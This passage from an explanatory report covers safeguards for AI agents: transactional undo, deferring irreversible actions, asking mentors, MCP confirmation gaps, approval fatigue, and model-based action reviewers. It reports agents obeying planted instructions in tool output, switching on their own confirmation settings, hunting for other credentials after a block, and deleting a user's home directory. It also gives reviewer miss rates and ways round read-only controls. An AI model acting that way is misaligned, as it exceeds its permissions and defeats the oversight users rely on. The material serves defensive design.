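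These checks require simple commands, so STRATUS forbids the agent to join commands or feed the output of one into another, because nobody could check every combination. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that a perfect undo remains difficult when a change affects an application's own data or the outside world. For example, restoring the checkout program's description brings back its memory limit, but not the shopping baskets it held in memory.

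The limit of 20 commands keeps each transaction short. It came from tests in which agents did better with more steps, up to about 15, and gained little after that.

The proof also assumes that only agents change the system. Real failures can spread while the diagnosis agent is reading logs. A surge in customer traffic can set off new alerts during a good repair, and STRATUS would then undo the repair. A failure that clears up by itself can make a useless repair look successful.

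The severity measure covers only what the owners monitor. It would miss a deleted backup, just as a measure that counts only failed checkouts would, so the commit rule alone would accept the deletion. The agent can also miss slow damage, because it measures severity soon after its last command. If a new version of a program fills up its memory over several hours, the agent will have committed the change long before the first alert.

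### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks that deliberately cause failures in emulated cloud systems. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS repaired 9 of the 13 failures in AIOpsLab, while the best of the other agents repaired 6 using the same model. In ITBench, it repaired 9 of 18, or 50%, compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. STRATUS was also slower, taking about 13.5 minutes on average for an AIOpsLab failure, while the next best agent took less than 4.

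They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab failures repaired (of 13) | ITBench failures repaired (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 | 9 |
| Tries again without undoing the last attempt | 3 | 9 |
| Tries only once | 2 | 2 |

In AIOpsLab, most of the improvement came from undo. An agent that retried without undo started from whatever state its failed repair had left, and it solved only one more problem than an agent with a single attempt. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 13 failures.

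Undo made no difference in ITBench, because of a weakness that shows how a copy can mislead. In eight of the problems, restarting the affected program removed the fault, because the software that had caused the fault no longer recognized the program. STRATUS found this by trial and error, and restarted programs one by one. Chen and colleagues point out that this might not work on real failures, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. The 50% score therefore probably overstates how well STRATUS would do outside the benchmark, and the test shows little about the value of undo.

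### What customers experience during a transaction

In the proof, the states in the middle of a transaction are "hidden". Other agents can't act on them, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. But these states can still affect customers. In the successful repair, customers experience the rise from 12 to 18. In the failed one, the agent stops every copy of the program before installing the faulty version. If that were the checkout program, nobody could buy anything until the undo agent had finished. The undo would restore the program, but customers who had given up might not come back.

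These periods could last several minutes. STRATUS took about 17.5 seconds per step in AIOpsLab, so a transaction of 20 commands would take nearly six minutes. There may also be several such periods, since STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five times in more than 30%. Nobody was using those emulated systems, so the failed attempts wasted only time and computing power, but each one could interrupt sales on the shop's live system.

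The guarantee is still valuable because it prevents an agent from making a failure permanently worse on the measures it tracks. But it limits the harm during a transaction only by limiting the number of commands. The owners could also cap severity by having STRATUS check it after every command and abort above a set value. That would stop the faulty installation earlier, but a cap of 17 would also have stopped the successful repair.

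### Holding back what can't be undone

STRATUS deals mainly with changes inside a cluster, but many tasks also involve people and companies outside it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the agent can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but it can't unsend the email.

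Atomix stands between the agent and its tools and treats each action according to its effect:

- It carries out reversible actions at once, such as the hotel booking. If the plan fails, it runs a compensating action for each one, starting with the latest.
- It holds back actions that can wait, such as writing a local file, and carries them out only when the plan commits.
- It also holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email. The agent receives a reply that the email is in the queue, and continues with its work.

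Atomix commits a plan only when the agent has finished all its steps and no earlier work on the same records is still under way. If another agent has changed something the plan relied on, Atomix aborts the plan and retries it with the new information. This protects against a problem that undo alone doesn't solve, where two agents read the same order and one cancels it while the other changes its address.

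Mohammadi and colleagues tested several ways of handling failed plans on a real mail and message endpoint. In each of 500 trials, the plan failed and the agent should not have sent its message.

| Method | Messages sent by mistake in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the event | 400 |
| Returning to a saved point and replaying the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Compensation did badly because no second action can unsend a message. Replaying was dangerous because the agent sometimes sent a message, returned to an earlier point, and sent it again. In another 500 trials, in which the plan succeeded, all the methods delivered the messages, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking everything. Two older methods that also hold messages back made no mistakes either, but they needed more code for each tool.

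Holding actions back makes less difference when agents are judged only on whether they finish their tasks. On a benchmark of online-shop tasks in which 30% of tool calls went wrong, agents with Atomix finished 57% of tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted changes. Agents that replayed from a saved point finished 53%, but with 30 tasks each, the difference is too small to show which method is better. Agents using most of the other methods finished 7% or less.

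All of this depends on somebody having described each tool correctly. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced mistakes into the descriptions and counted the consequences.

| Mistake in the tool's description | Conflicting changes in 200 trials | Irreversible effects that leaked in 200 trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Lists more records than the tool uses | 0 | 0 |
| Lists fewer records than the tool uses | 66 | 0 |
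| Gives the wrong class of effect | 0 | 17 |
| Has no compensating action | 0 | 35 |

Listing too many records only makes other agents wait unnecessarily, but the other mistakes do real harm. If a programmer labels "send email" as reversible, Atomix sends the email immediately. If a compensating action is missing, Atomix can alert a person, but by then the effect has already left the system.

Even with correct descriptions, Atomix has three limits. First, outsiders can see reversible actions, such as a price change, before Atomix cancels them. Second, a plan with two or more irreversible actions can fail halfway, for example when the first email has gone out and the mail service rejects the second. Third, Atomix doesn't check whether a plan makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid plans until Mohammadi and colleagues added a check written to catch them.

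Holding an action back also limits exploration, because the agent doesn't find out what the action does. This is a serious problem if the agent wants to know whether the payment company will accept a charge and learns only that the charge is in the queue, though it hardly matters for a confirmation email. Some services avoid the problem by splitting the action into two steps. The agent first makes a reservation, which shows whether the action would work, and then confirms or cancels it.

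### Learning how to get back

In STRATUS and Atomix, people decide beforehand how to reverse each action. Reinforcement-learning researchers have tried to let the agent learn this itself. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) aimed to spare people the work of resetting a robot after every attempt. A robot that knocks an object out of reach can't learn anything more until somebody puts the object back.

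Their agent learns two policies at once. The forward policy tries to do the task, and the reset policy tries to return to the starting position. The agent also learns a value *Q*_reset(*s*, *a*), which estimates how well the reset policy would do if the agent took action *a* in state *s*. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability of getting back. The agent may take the action only if

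*Q*_reset(*s*, *a*) > *Q*_min

where *Q*_min is a threshold that the researchers choose. If the value is too low, the reset policy takes over before the action happens. The idea resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's rule that a rover must be able to return home, but this agent needs no map. As it learns to get back from more places, it can explore further.

On a simulated task of pushing a puck, this method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually did equally well. With a simulated running robot near a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many resets and did better, probably because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

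The method reduces irreversible mistakes but still makes some, especially early on, when the reset policy knows little. The agent decides it is stuck only after several failed attempts to return, and then a person has to help. A person can move a puck back, but can't restore a dropped database table that has no backup.

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) has an agent learn to estimate the probability that it will return to its present state within a certain number of steps after taking an action. The agent loses some reward for actions with a low probability of return. If an action turns out much worse than expected, a ready-made rollback puts the agent back where it was.

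In a grid with a cliff along one edge, an ordinary learner fell an average of 2.2 times per episode, while the new agent, which combines rollback with a learned penalty, fell 0.004 times. The learned penalty contributed nothing to this improvement. With rollback alone, the agent fell just as rarely and earned slightly more reward, whereas the penalty alone made it fall slightly more often than the ordinary learner.

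A second test, in which a simulated taxi picks up and delivers passengers, suggests how rollback achieved its results. The ordinary learner made about 110 illegal pick-ups or drop-offs per episode. With rollback, the number was close to zero, but the agent rolled back about 110 times per episode. It apparently kept making the same kinds of mistakes, and rollback cancelled them. That is good enough if undo works perfectly and has no drawbacks. On a live system, where each mistake may interrupt customers before it is undone, the agent would also have to learn to make fewer mistakes.

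The rollback was also simulated. Sorstkins and colleagues assume that the agent can always return to its previous state, but note that this may be hard to provide in a real system. Their results therefore show how useful an undo can be to a learning agent, but not how to build one.

### What undo cannot reach

Some effects cannot be undone, however well the owners build their copies and rollbacks. The clearest example is a message that somebody has read. Atomix can hold an email until the rest of the plan has succeeded, but if the plan itself was a mistake, the email still goes out. The shop can send a correction to its ten thousand customers, but some of them will have acted on the first message.

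Disclosing data is also hard to undo. If the agent asks for help on a public forum and posts part of a log that contains customers' addresses, deleting the post doesn't remove the copies other people have made. This can happen even when the agent is working on a fork, if the fork contains real customer records and has internet access. The owners can fill the fork with invented customers instead, but then it may lack the one unusual order that was causing the fault. STRATUS would not detect the disclosure, because a leaked address doesn't trigger an alert or harm a server.

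An agent can also destroy the means of undoing its own mistakes, as the PocketOS agent would have done if Railway had not kept separate backups. Saved states are therefore useful only if the agent's credentials can't reach them. This applies both to the backup volume where STRATUS moves deleted files and to a database's nightly backup. Even a backup that survives contains only the data that existed when it was made. If the shop restores last night's copy of the orders table, it loses today's orders.

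## The case for asking before a risky action

Before the agent does something that no backup could repair, it can ask somebody who knows the system better. The shop's database administrator may know that the accountants still need the table orders_old every spring, which the agent might otherwise discover only after deleting it. Asking is most useful when the agent is unsure what an action will do and a mistake could be permanent. If the agent could reverse the mistake, it can try the action on a copy or undo it afterwards. If the effects are certain, as when the shop charges a customer for an order just placed, asking only adds delay.

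### Why trying everything ends badly

An agent that can't ask for help can't make up for it by exploring longer. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents meant to do well in any environment a computer could simulate. An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in every one of these environments, its expected reward eventually approaches the best it could still earn from its present position. This standard is lenient, because an agent in an inescapable trap meets it automatically. Even so, they proved that any agent meeting it will, with probability 1, eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it no longer gets any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. A capable agent in the real world would have to lose many of its other powers to become incapacitated in this sense.

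In the proof, an agent tries something a hundred times, always with poor results, and never tries it again. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give it the highest reward forever after the 101st attempt. The agent never gets that reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent has to make the 101st attempt and, by the same argument, a 102nd. It therefore repeats every course of action endlessly, in every situation that keeps recurring. If one course has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually, as is one that keeps acting at random.

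The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. The second, "No Heaven", is that the real environment never offers endless near-perfect reward. Without the second assumption, an agent that had found such a reward could safely stop exploring.

A language model doesn't fit the first assumption well, because it gives no serious weight to the idea that dropping one more table will bring endless reward. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the shop's agent will wreck the shop. It does show that we can't expect an agent to survive if it must find the best policy in every possible system by its own trials. Cohen and colleagues think an agent can reasonably stop exploring once another trial no longer seems worth the risk, although it may then miss something better.

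An agent called Mentee leaves all its exploring to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. As it learns, the probability of handing over falls to zero, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 6.7% of its steps and earned more reward than the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. The guarantee about its eventual performance doesn't make it safe on the other steps, where it acts on its own beliefs and could walk into a trap because it has generalized badly.

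### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues, whose "Heaven or Hell" example shows that trial and error can't be enough, have proved a stronger result about asking. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, and nobody resets it after a mistake. At any step it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the present state. The agent decides whether to ask as follows:

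1. A learning rule guesses what the mentor would do.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier state in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that state differs from the present one by more than a threshold ε, the agent asks and does what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise it takes the guessed action. It also asks at random now and then, to improve later guesses.

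The guarantee concerns regret, which here means the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same place. Over *T* steps, in a system whose state consists of *n* numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2))

Because the exponent is below 1, the agent's average shortfall and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero, though perhaps very slowly. Without constants and logarithms, the bound on that share after a million steps is 3% when *n* is 1 and 53% when *n* is 10. In the second case, it would fall to 10% only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that started with records of past work might need to ask far fewer questions.

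Each assumption does a particular job in the proof:

- **The mentor** supplies what the agent can't safely find out by trying. The mentor may be imperfect, but the agent is then only sure to do about as well as an imperfect mentor.
- **Local generalization** lets the agent reuse an answer. If μ(*s*, *a*) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action *a* in state *s*, and *m*(*s*) is the mentor's action there, then |μ(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *m*(*s′*))| ≤ *L* × distance(*s*, *s′*). A wrong guess in a familiar state therefore adds at most *L*ε to the risk.
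- **A perfect sense of distance** tells the agent when a state is unfamiliar.
- **A learnable mentor** keeps wrong guesses rare. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples.
- **A limited range of states** keeps the number of questions down. The agent may have to ask in each region of width ε, and the number of regions grows like 1/εⁿ.

The proof then weighs the number of wrong guesses against the harm each can do. The number grows roughly like *T*^(1/(2*n*+2)), but the agent sets ε to *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)), so the possible harm from each wrong guess shrinks faster than the number grows. The total added risk of catastrophe therefore goes to zero as runs get longer. An agent that avoids catastrophe almost as well as its mentor also visits almost the same states, and Plaut and colleagues use this to extend their result from safety to reward.

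The sense of distance is the hardest of these to provide at the shop. Plaut and colleagues describe a similar problem with X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumped for any spot over 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would look alike but call for different decisions. They reply that a better description of the two cases would put them far apart. A good description of two tables would likewise include whether anyone still uses them, but finding that out is often the reason for asking. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

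Other researchers have had the agent ask for help once it is already stuck. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues trained simulated robots to recognize states they couldn't leave and then call a person. On tasks such as moving objects, the robots needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. A person can also find the step that left the robot stuck by checking whether it could still recover halfway through its run, then repeating the check on the half that contains the step. A 10,000-step run takes about 14 checks. Because this help comes after the mistake, it suits an agent that somebody can rescue.

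In both Cohen's and Plaut's work, the mentor chooses the action. In most of today's tools, the agent proposes an action and a person approves it, which makes the person's task harder. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions merely because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognize the danger. Such a mentor is safe to imitate but might approve the same actions if an agent proposed them.

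### Whether anyone asks

Often, nobody asks the user before an agent acts. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require anyone to enforce this. An agent reaches its tools through an MCP server, a program that offers them. The host can prompt the user before forwarding a call to the server. The server can instead send the host a question to show the user, which the protocol calls elicitation, but many hosts don't support it. The server also can't detect whether the host has already asked.

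In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how these two safeguards combine. They found that one server for mapping software skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but many hosts do not gate those calls.

For the server side, Yao and colleagues took 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. A program flagged 1,995 tools in them as possibly destructive. Language models classified a sample of 366 of these tools and judged 269 destructive, including some that can run arbitrary commands. Two people checked 60 of the classifications and agreed with the models about the kind of confirmation in 58. Yao and colleagues also read 40 repositories in full to correct for tools the program had missed.

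| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Asks for no confirmation, though it may label the tool destructive | 90% (probably between 82% and 95%) |
| Asks for a confirmation that the model can give by itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't show the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has agreed | 0.5% |

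If a model can confirm its own actions, a confirmation step does little to stop it from completing an action it has already chosen. Yao and colleagues planted an instruction in a tool's output, telling agents to delete a note the user hadn't asked them to delete. Four of five inexpensive models did so in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did. On a server that required a "confirm" setting, models that tried the deletion usually switched the setting on themselves, even when the planted text didn't mention it. They succeeded in 127 of 169 such attempts.

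Hosts were little better. Yao and colleagues traced an ordinary tool call through 41 popular open-source hosts, 25 of them applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. Thirty-two, including all the toolkits, have no approval step. Of the other nine, seven prompt the user by default, one decides from the tool's annotations, and one has a language model judge the call.

They then paired every sampled destructive tool with every application. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without anyone's approval. The table shows what three changes to the defaults would do.

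| Default in the 25 applications | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses because it can't ask | User gets asked about a flagged but harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has agreed | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

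Changing the hosts would help most, because few servers provide a question for hosts to show. The remaining 5.4% is destructive tools labeled as safe. Making every server refuse would close the gap completely, but it would leave most destructive tools unusable, sometimes even when the host already had the user's approval.

These figures count pairs of programs, so they don't show how often unapproved actions happen. They also depend on which applications are included. Adding seven closed-source ones, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the present figure from 60.7% to 47.5%. The last column supports the main objection to asking by default, which is that users who are repeatedly asked about harmless actions may stop reading the questions.

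### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all permission prompts. The rate was 93% according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't show that users are careless or that they trust the agent. If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 99% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may also come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving.

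To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. Participants refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

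The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than an administrator of a real shop. The fall over a session may also be partly because people who approve without reading get through more prompts, and so make up more of the later responses. But even the early figure is low. If people also caught 13.6% of dangerous calls to MCP tools, and every application-tool pair were equally likely to produce one, asking in about 95% of pairs would stop only about 13% of the dangerous calls.

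Prompts can also give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found this problem in 31 of them. A prompt may show a command that runs a script, for example, but not what the script will do to the user's files. In 80 of the reports, the user had allowed actions without prompts. Many people switch prompts off when they appear too often. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

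An agent can reduce this burden by asking about whole plans. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about quality rather than danger, but they show that people read and dispute proposals when their opinion matters. The shop's agent could ask once about its plan to restore the previous version of the payment program, instead of about each command.

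When an agent asks for approval, it should also explain what is at stake. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. An administrator can judge the risk from "Delete orders_old: 2 million rows, no backup, last read in April", but not from the bare command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)* describes software that lets the user edit an action before approving it, rather than only accept or reject it. The administrator could then change "delete" to "rename", acting more like the theorists' mentor, who supplies the safe action.

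### Letting another model decide

Because people tire of approval prompts, Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that screens risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic calls this auto mode and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026.

In the design that Anthropic described in March, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Other actions go to a quick filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the model reviews it again with more careful reasoning. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the second review reduced this to 0.4%. But on a set of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second review also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

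Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. At these rates, the reviewer would stop about 8 of the dangerous actions and miss the other 2, and it would also stop about 40 harmless ones. Without the reviewer, a person would have to look for the 10 dangerous requests among thousands. However, the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

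OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex, is called Auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7. Codex found another way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas without the reviewer it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

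| Reviewer and source | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic, March | 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic, August | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic, August | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | 7% (12% before) |
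| Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues, April | Artificial cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |

The two products were tested differently, so the rows can't be used to rank them. Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review rejected 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. This is only a rough measure of false alarms, since users approve dangerous requests too.

Auto mode can miss far more risky actions when the user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave it deliberately ambiguous requests about running software systems, and it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. One reason was that the reviewer doesn't check edits to project files. Such an edit is easy to reverse in an ordinary code project, but at the shop a changed configuration file might reach the live system within minutes.

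Ambiguity also explains most of the misses that Anthropic examined. The reviewer usually recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each fix outweighed the benefits.

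The reviewer also lacks some of the information it needs. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, and the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions. If the shop's agent has read that the nightly backup failed, the reviewer isn't given that information. Anthropic has since begun to supply facts about the system in particular cases. For instance, the reviewer now receives the current state of the files before a git command that could discard unsaved work.

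A reviewer can protect only against actions that reach it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox, so the owners have to keep production credentials out of the sandbox, as they would with a copy. Users can also turn Auto-review off. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that GPT-5.6 most commonly deleted files unexpectedly when it had full access and ran without a sandbox or Auto-review. The model had tried to set up a temporary directory and mistakenly deleted the user's home directory.

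A blocked agent may also look for another route to the same result, as the PocketOS agent did when its login details failed. Anthropic's reviewer has a rule against searching for other credentials in this way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decisions back to a person.

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems, even though testers in a study missed 86% of dangerous commands and the reviewer missed 11%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through, so adding their judgement to the reviewer's would have achieved almost nothing. But they were interrupted repeatedly over a project that wasn't theirs, so their results don't show how well the shop's administrator would do with one question a week about a table they know.

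## Whether labels can say in advance which operations are read-only

Asking an administrator only one question a week works only if something has already separated the agent's harmless operations from the rest. The other approaches rely on similar sorting. A read-only credential needs a list of operations that count as reading, and STRATUS needs a list of commands it can't reverse.

The entries on such lists are labels. A label is enforced if a program refuses operations that don't fit it, and merely declared if it is written down but nothing checks it. Enforcement can be weaker than it sounds, because the program usually checks only an operation's name and relies on someone's earlier judgement that everything under that name leaves the system unchanged.

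### Safe methods in HTTP

In HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use, every request carries such a label, called a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit a form. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, classes four methods as "safe": GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE. A method is safe if the program sending the request (the client) does not ask for or expect any change to the server's state. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden.

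Under this definition, a safe request can still cause changes. Most servers add a line to a log for every request, and this doesn't make a request unsafe, even though the log might fill the disk and crash the server. Following an advertisement is also a safe request, although it often charges the advertiser. Such requests count as safe under the standard because the client didn't ask for these effects and so "cannot be held accountable" for them.

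Fielding (2002) explained on a standards mailing list that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET to be safe but not its results, so if a GET costs somebody money, whoever built the server is at fault. Prescod likewise argued that safety in HTTP is about responsibility, unlike the absence of side effects in a programming language.

A rule that assigns responsibility works well when the client and server have different owners. A search engine can fetch millions of pages without asking each site's owner first, because owners have a duty to keep harmful actions away from GET. But the online shop owns both the agent and the server. If the agent's GET deletes an order, the server is at fault under the standard, but the shop still loses the order.

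### Google Web Accelerator, May 2005

In 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, a program that fetched the links on a page before the user clicked them, so that pages seemed to load faster. On 5 May, customers of the software company 37signals reported that their pages in Backpack, its online organizer, were disappearing. The next day, Jason Fried (2005) explained in *Google Web Accelerator* that the accelerator was following Backpack's "delete" links, which were ordinary links that browsers follow with GET.

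Two protections had worked until then, but neither stopped the accelerator. Backpack showed the prompt "Are you sure you want to delete this?", but the prompt was a script in the page, and the accelerator bypassed it. The links were also behind a login, which had kept search engines out but not the accelerator, because it ran in the user's own browser, where the user had already logged in. A reader commenting on Fried's post reported losing important sales leads from a company database in the same way. 37signals stopped the deletions by rejecting requests that the accelerator had marked as prefetching.

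Developers disagreed about who was at fault. The standard at the time said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued that this wording allowed exceptions for good reasons, that many developers had considered a login reason enough, and that Google had ignored how people built websites. Others replied that a site that deletes things on GET is broken. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, first defended delete links behind a login, then changed his mind. Even without the accelerator, a malicious page could make a logged-in user's browser send the same requests.

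Google had interpreted the label correctly, but the label was wrong on many sites. Bicking thought it unrealistic to expect people to fix every old, unmaintained application. He noticed that a later version of the accelerator no longer seemed to prefetch addresses containing variables, the part after a question mark. Google had apparently stopped relying on the label for those addresses, where it was most likely to be wrong.

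The current standard is stricter. If an address such as "page?do=delete" performs an unsafe action, the owner must disable that action for requests that use a safe method such as GET. But a client still can't tell from the address whether the owner has complied. If the shop's agent could send only GET requests, it would do no harm on a well-built site, but it could still have deleted the contents of Backpack.

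### Commands and queries in program code

Programmers have a similar convention for the routines inside a program, which Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, called command–query separation in *Object-Oriented Software Construction* (1988). Each routine should either change something (a command) or return information (a query), but not both, so that running a query doesn't change the answer. If every routine follows the rule, a programmer can add, repeat or reorder queries without affecting what the program does.

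Most languages don't enforce Meyer's separation of queries from commands, so a programmer can write a routine called `get_basket` that creates a basket when it finds none. Meyer also allowed a query to make internal changes that its callers can't detect, such as saving a result so it can answer faster next time.

Even such internal changes can matter. LinkedHashMap, a lookup table in Java's standard library, can keep its entries in order of most recent use. In that mode, looking up an entry with `get` moves it to the end, which Java's documentation describes as a structural modification. Two parts of a program can therefore interfere with each other even if both only look things up in the same table.

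### What enforced labels guarantee

A database can enforce the distinction between operations that only read data and those that change it. In the PostgreSQL database, a program can open a read-only transaction, in which the database refuses commands that insert, update or delete rows in ordinary tables, and commands that create, alter or drop tables. PostgreSQL's manual calls this a "high-level notion of read-only" because the database may still write to disk, for example to temporary tables.

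The guarantee lasts only as long as the transaction, and the program that opened the transaction can also end it. Anthropic's example MCP server for PostgreSQL had a query tool that was meant to be read-only. It opened a read-only transaction and ran whatever text the agent supplied. In 2025, researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, showed that this text could begin with COMMIT, which ends the transaction, and continue with a command that drops everything in the database. PostgreSQL enforced the read-only restriction correctly, but the agent could remove the restriction by ending the transaction. If the server had used a database account with permission only to read the tables, PostgreSQL would have refused the second command.

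Kubernetes attaches its labels to permissions, each of which combines a verb with a kind of object. "Get", "list" and "watch" read objects, while "create", "update", "patch" and "delete" change them. With the usual settings, Kubernetes refuses any request that no permission covers, so an agent that may only "get" and "list" the checkout program's settings can't edit them.

The weak point is how Kubernetes determines which verb a request needs. Monitoring tools often have permission to "get" an object called nodes/proxy so they can collect measurements from the Kubernetes program on each server. In January 2026, the security researcher Graham Helton showed that anyone with this permission could also run commands inside the programs on those servers. A connection for running commands can start as an HTTP GET, which Kubernetes translated into the verb "get". Kubernetes had in effect relied on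 the HTTP label, which was wrong for this kind of request, as it was for Backpack's delete links. The maintainers considered the behaviour intended and recommended narrower permissions.

The cloud provider AWS gives every action in its services one of five access levels: List, Read, Write, Tagging and Permissions management. AWS enforces permissions for each named action, so an account without permission to delete a database can't delete one. But AWS also chooses each action's level, so an owner who grants every action at the Read level is trusting that AWS classified them all correctly.

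One Read action, ReceiveMessage, fetches messages from a queue in Amazon's message service. Fetching a message hides it from every other program for 30 seconds by default. The owner can also set the queue to move a message elsewhere after a certain number of fetches. If the shop passes new orders through such a queue, an agent that fetches a few to inspect them delays those orders, and one that fetches them repeatedly could divert them from the program that ships them.

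Enforcement still makes a great difference. All three systems blocked the operations that most obviously change something, as promised, whereas a label that is only declared doesn't guarantee even that. The failures came through specific gaps that owners can close once they know about them.

### The four MCP annotations

Agents that use MCP mostly get declared labels. Since March 2025, the protocol has let a server attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains what each annotation means and how a host might use it.

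| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if the server gives none | What a host might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may be destructive, not just additions | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
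| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True | Check the output for planted instructions |

If a server provides no annotations, its tools are assumed by default to make destructive changes, to be unsafe to repeat and to reach the outside world. Hosts that apply these assumptions follow the principle of fail-safe defaults, but many hosts don't apply them.

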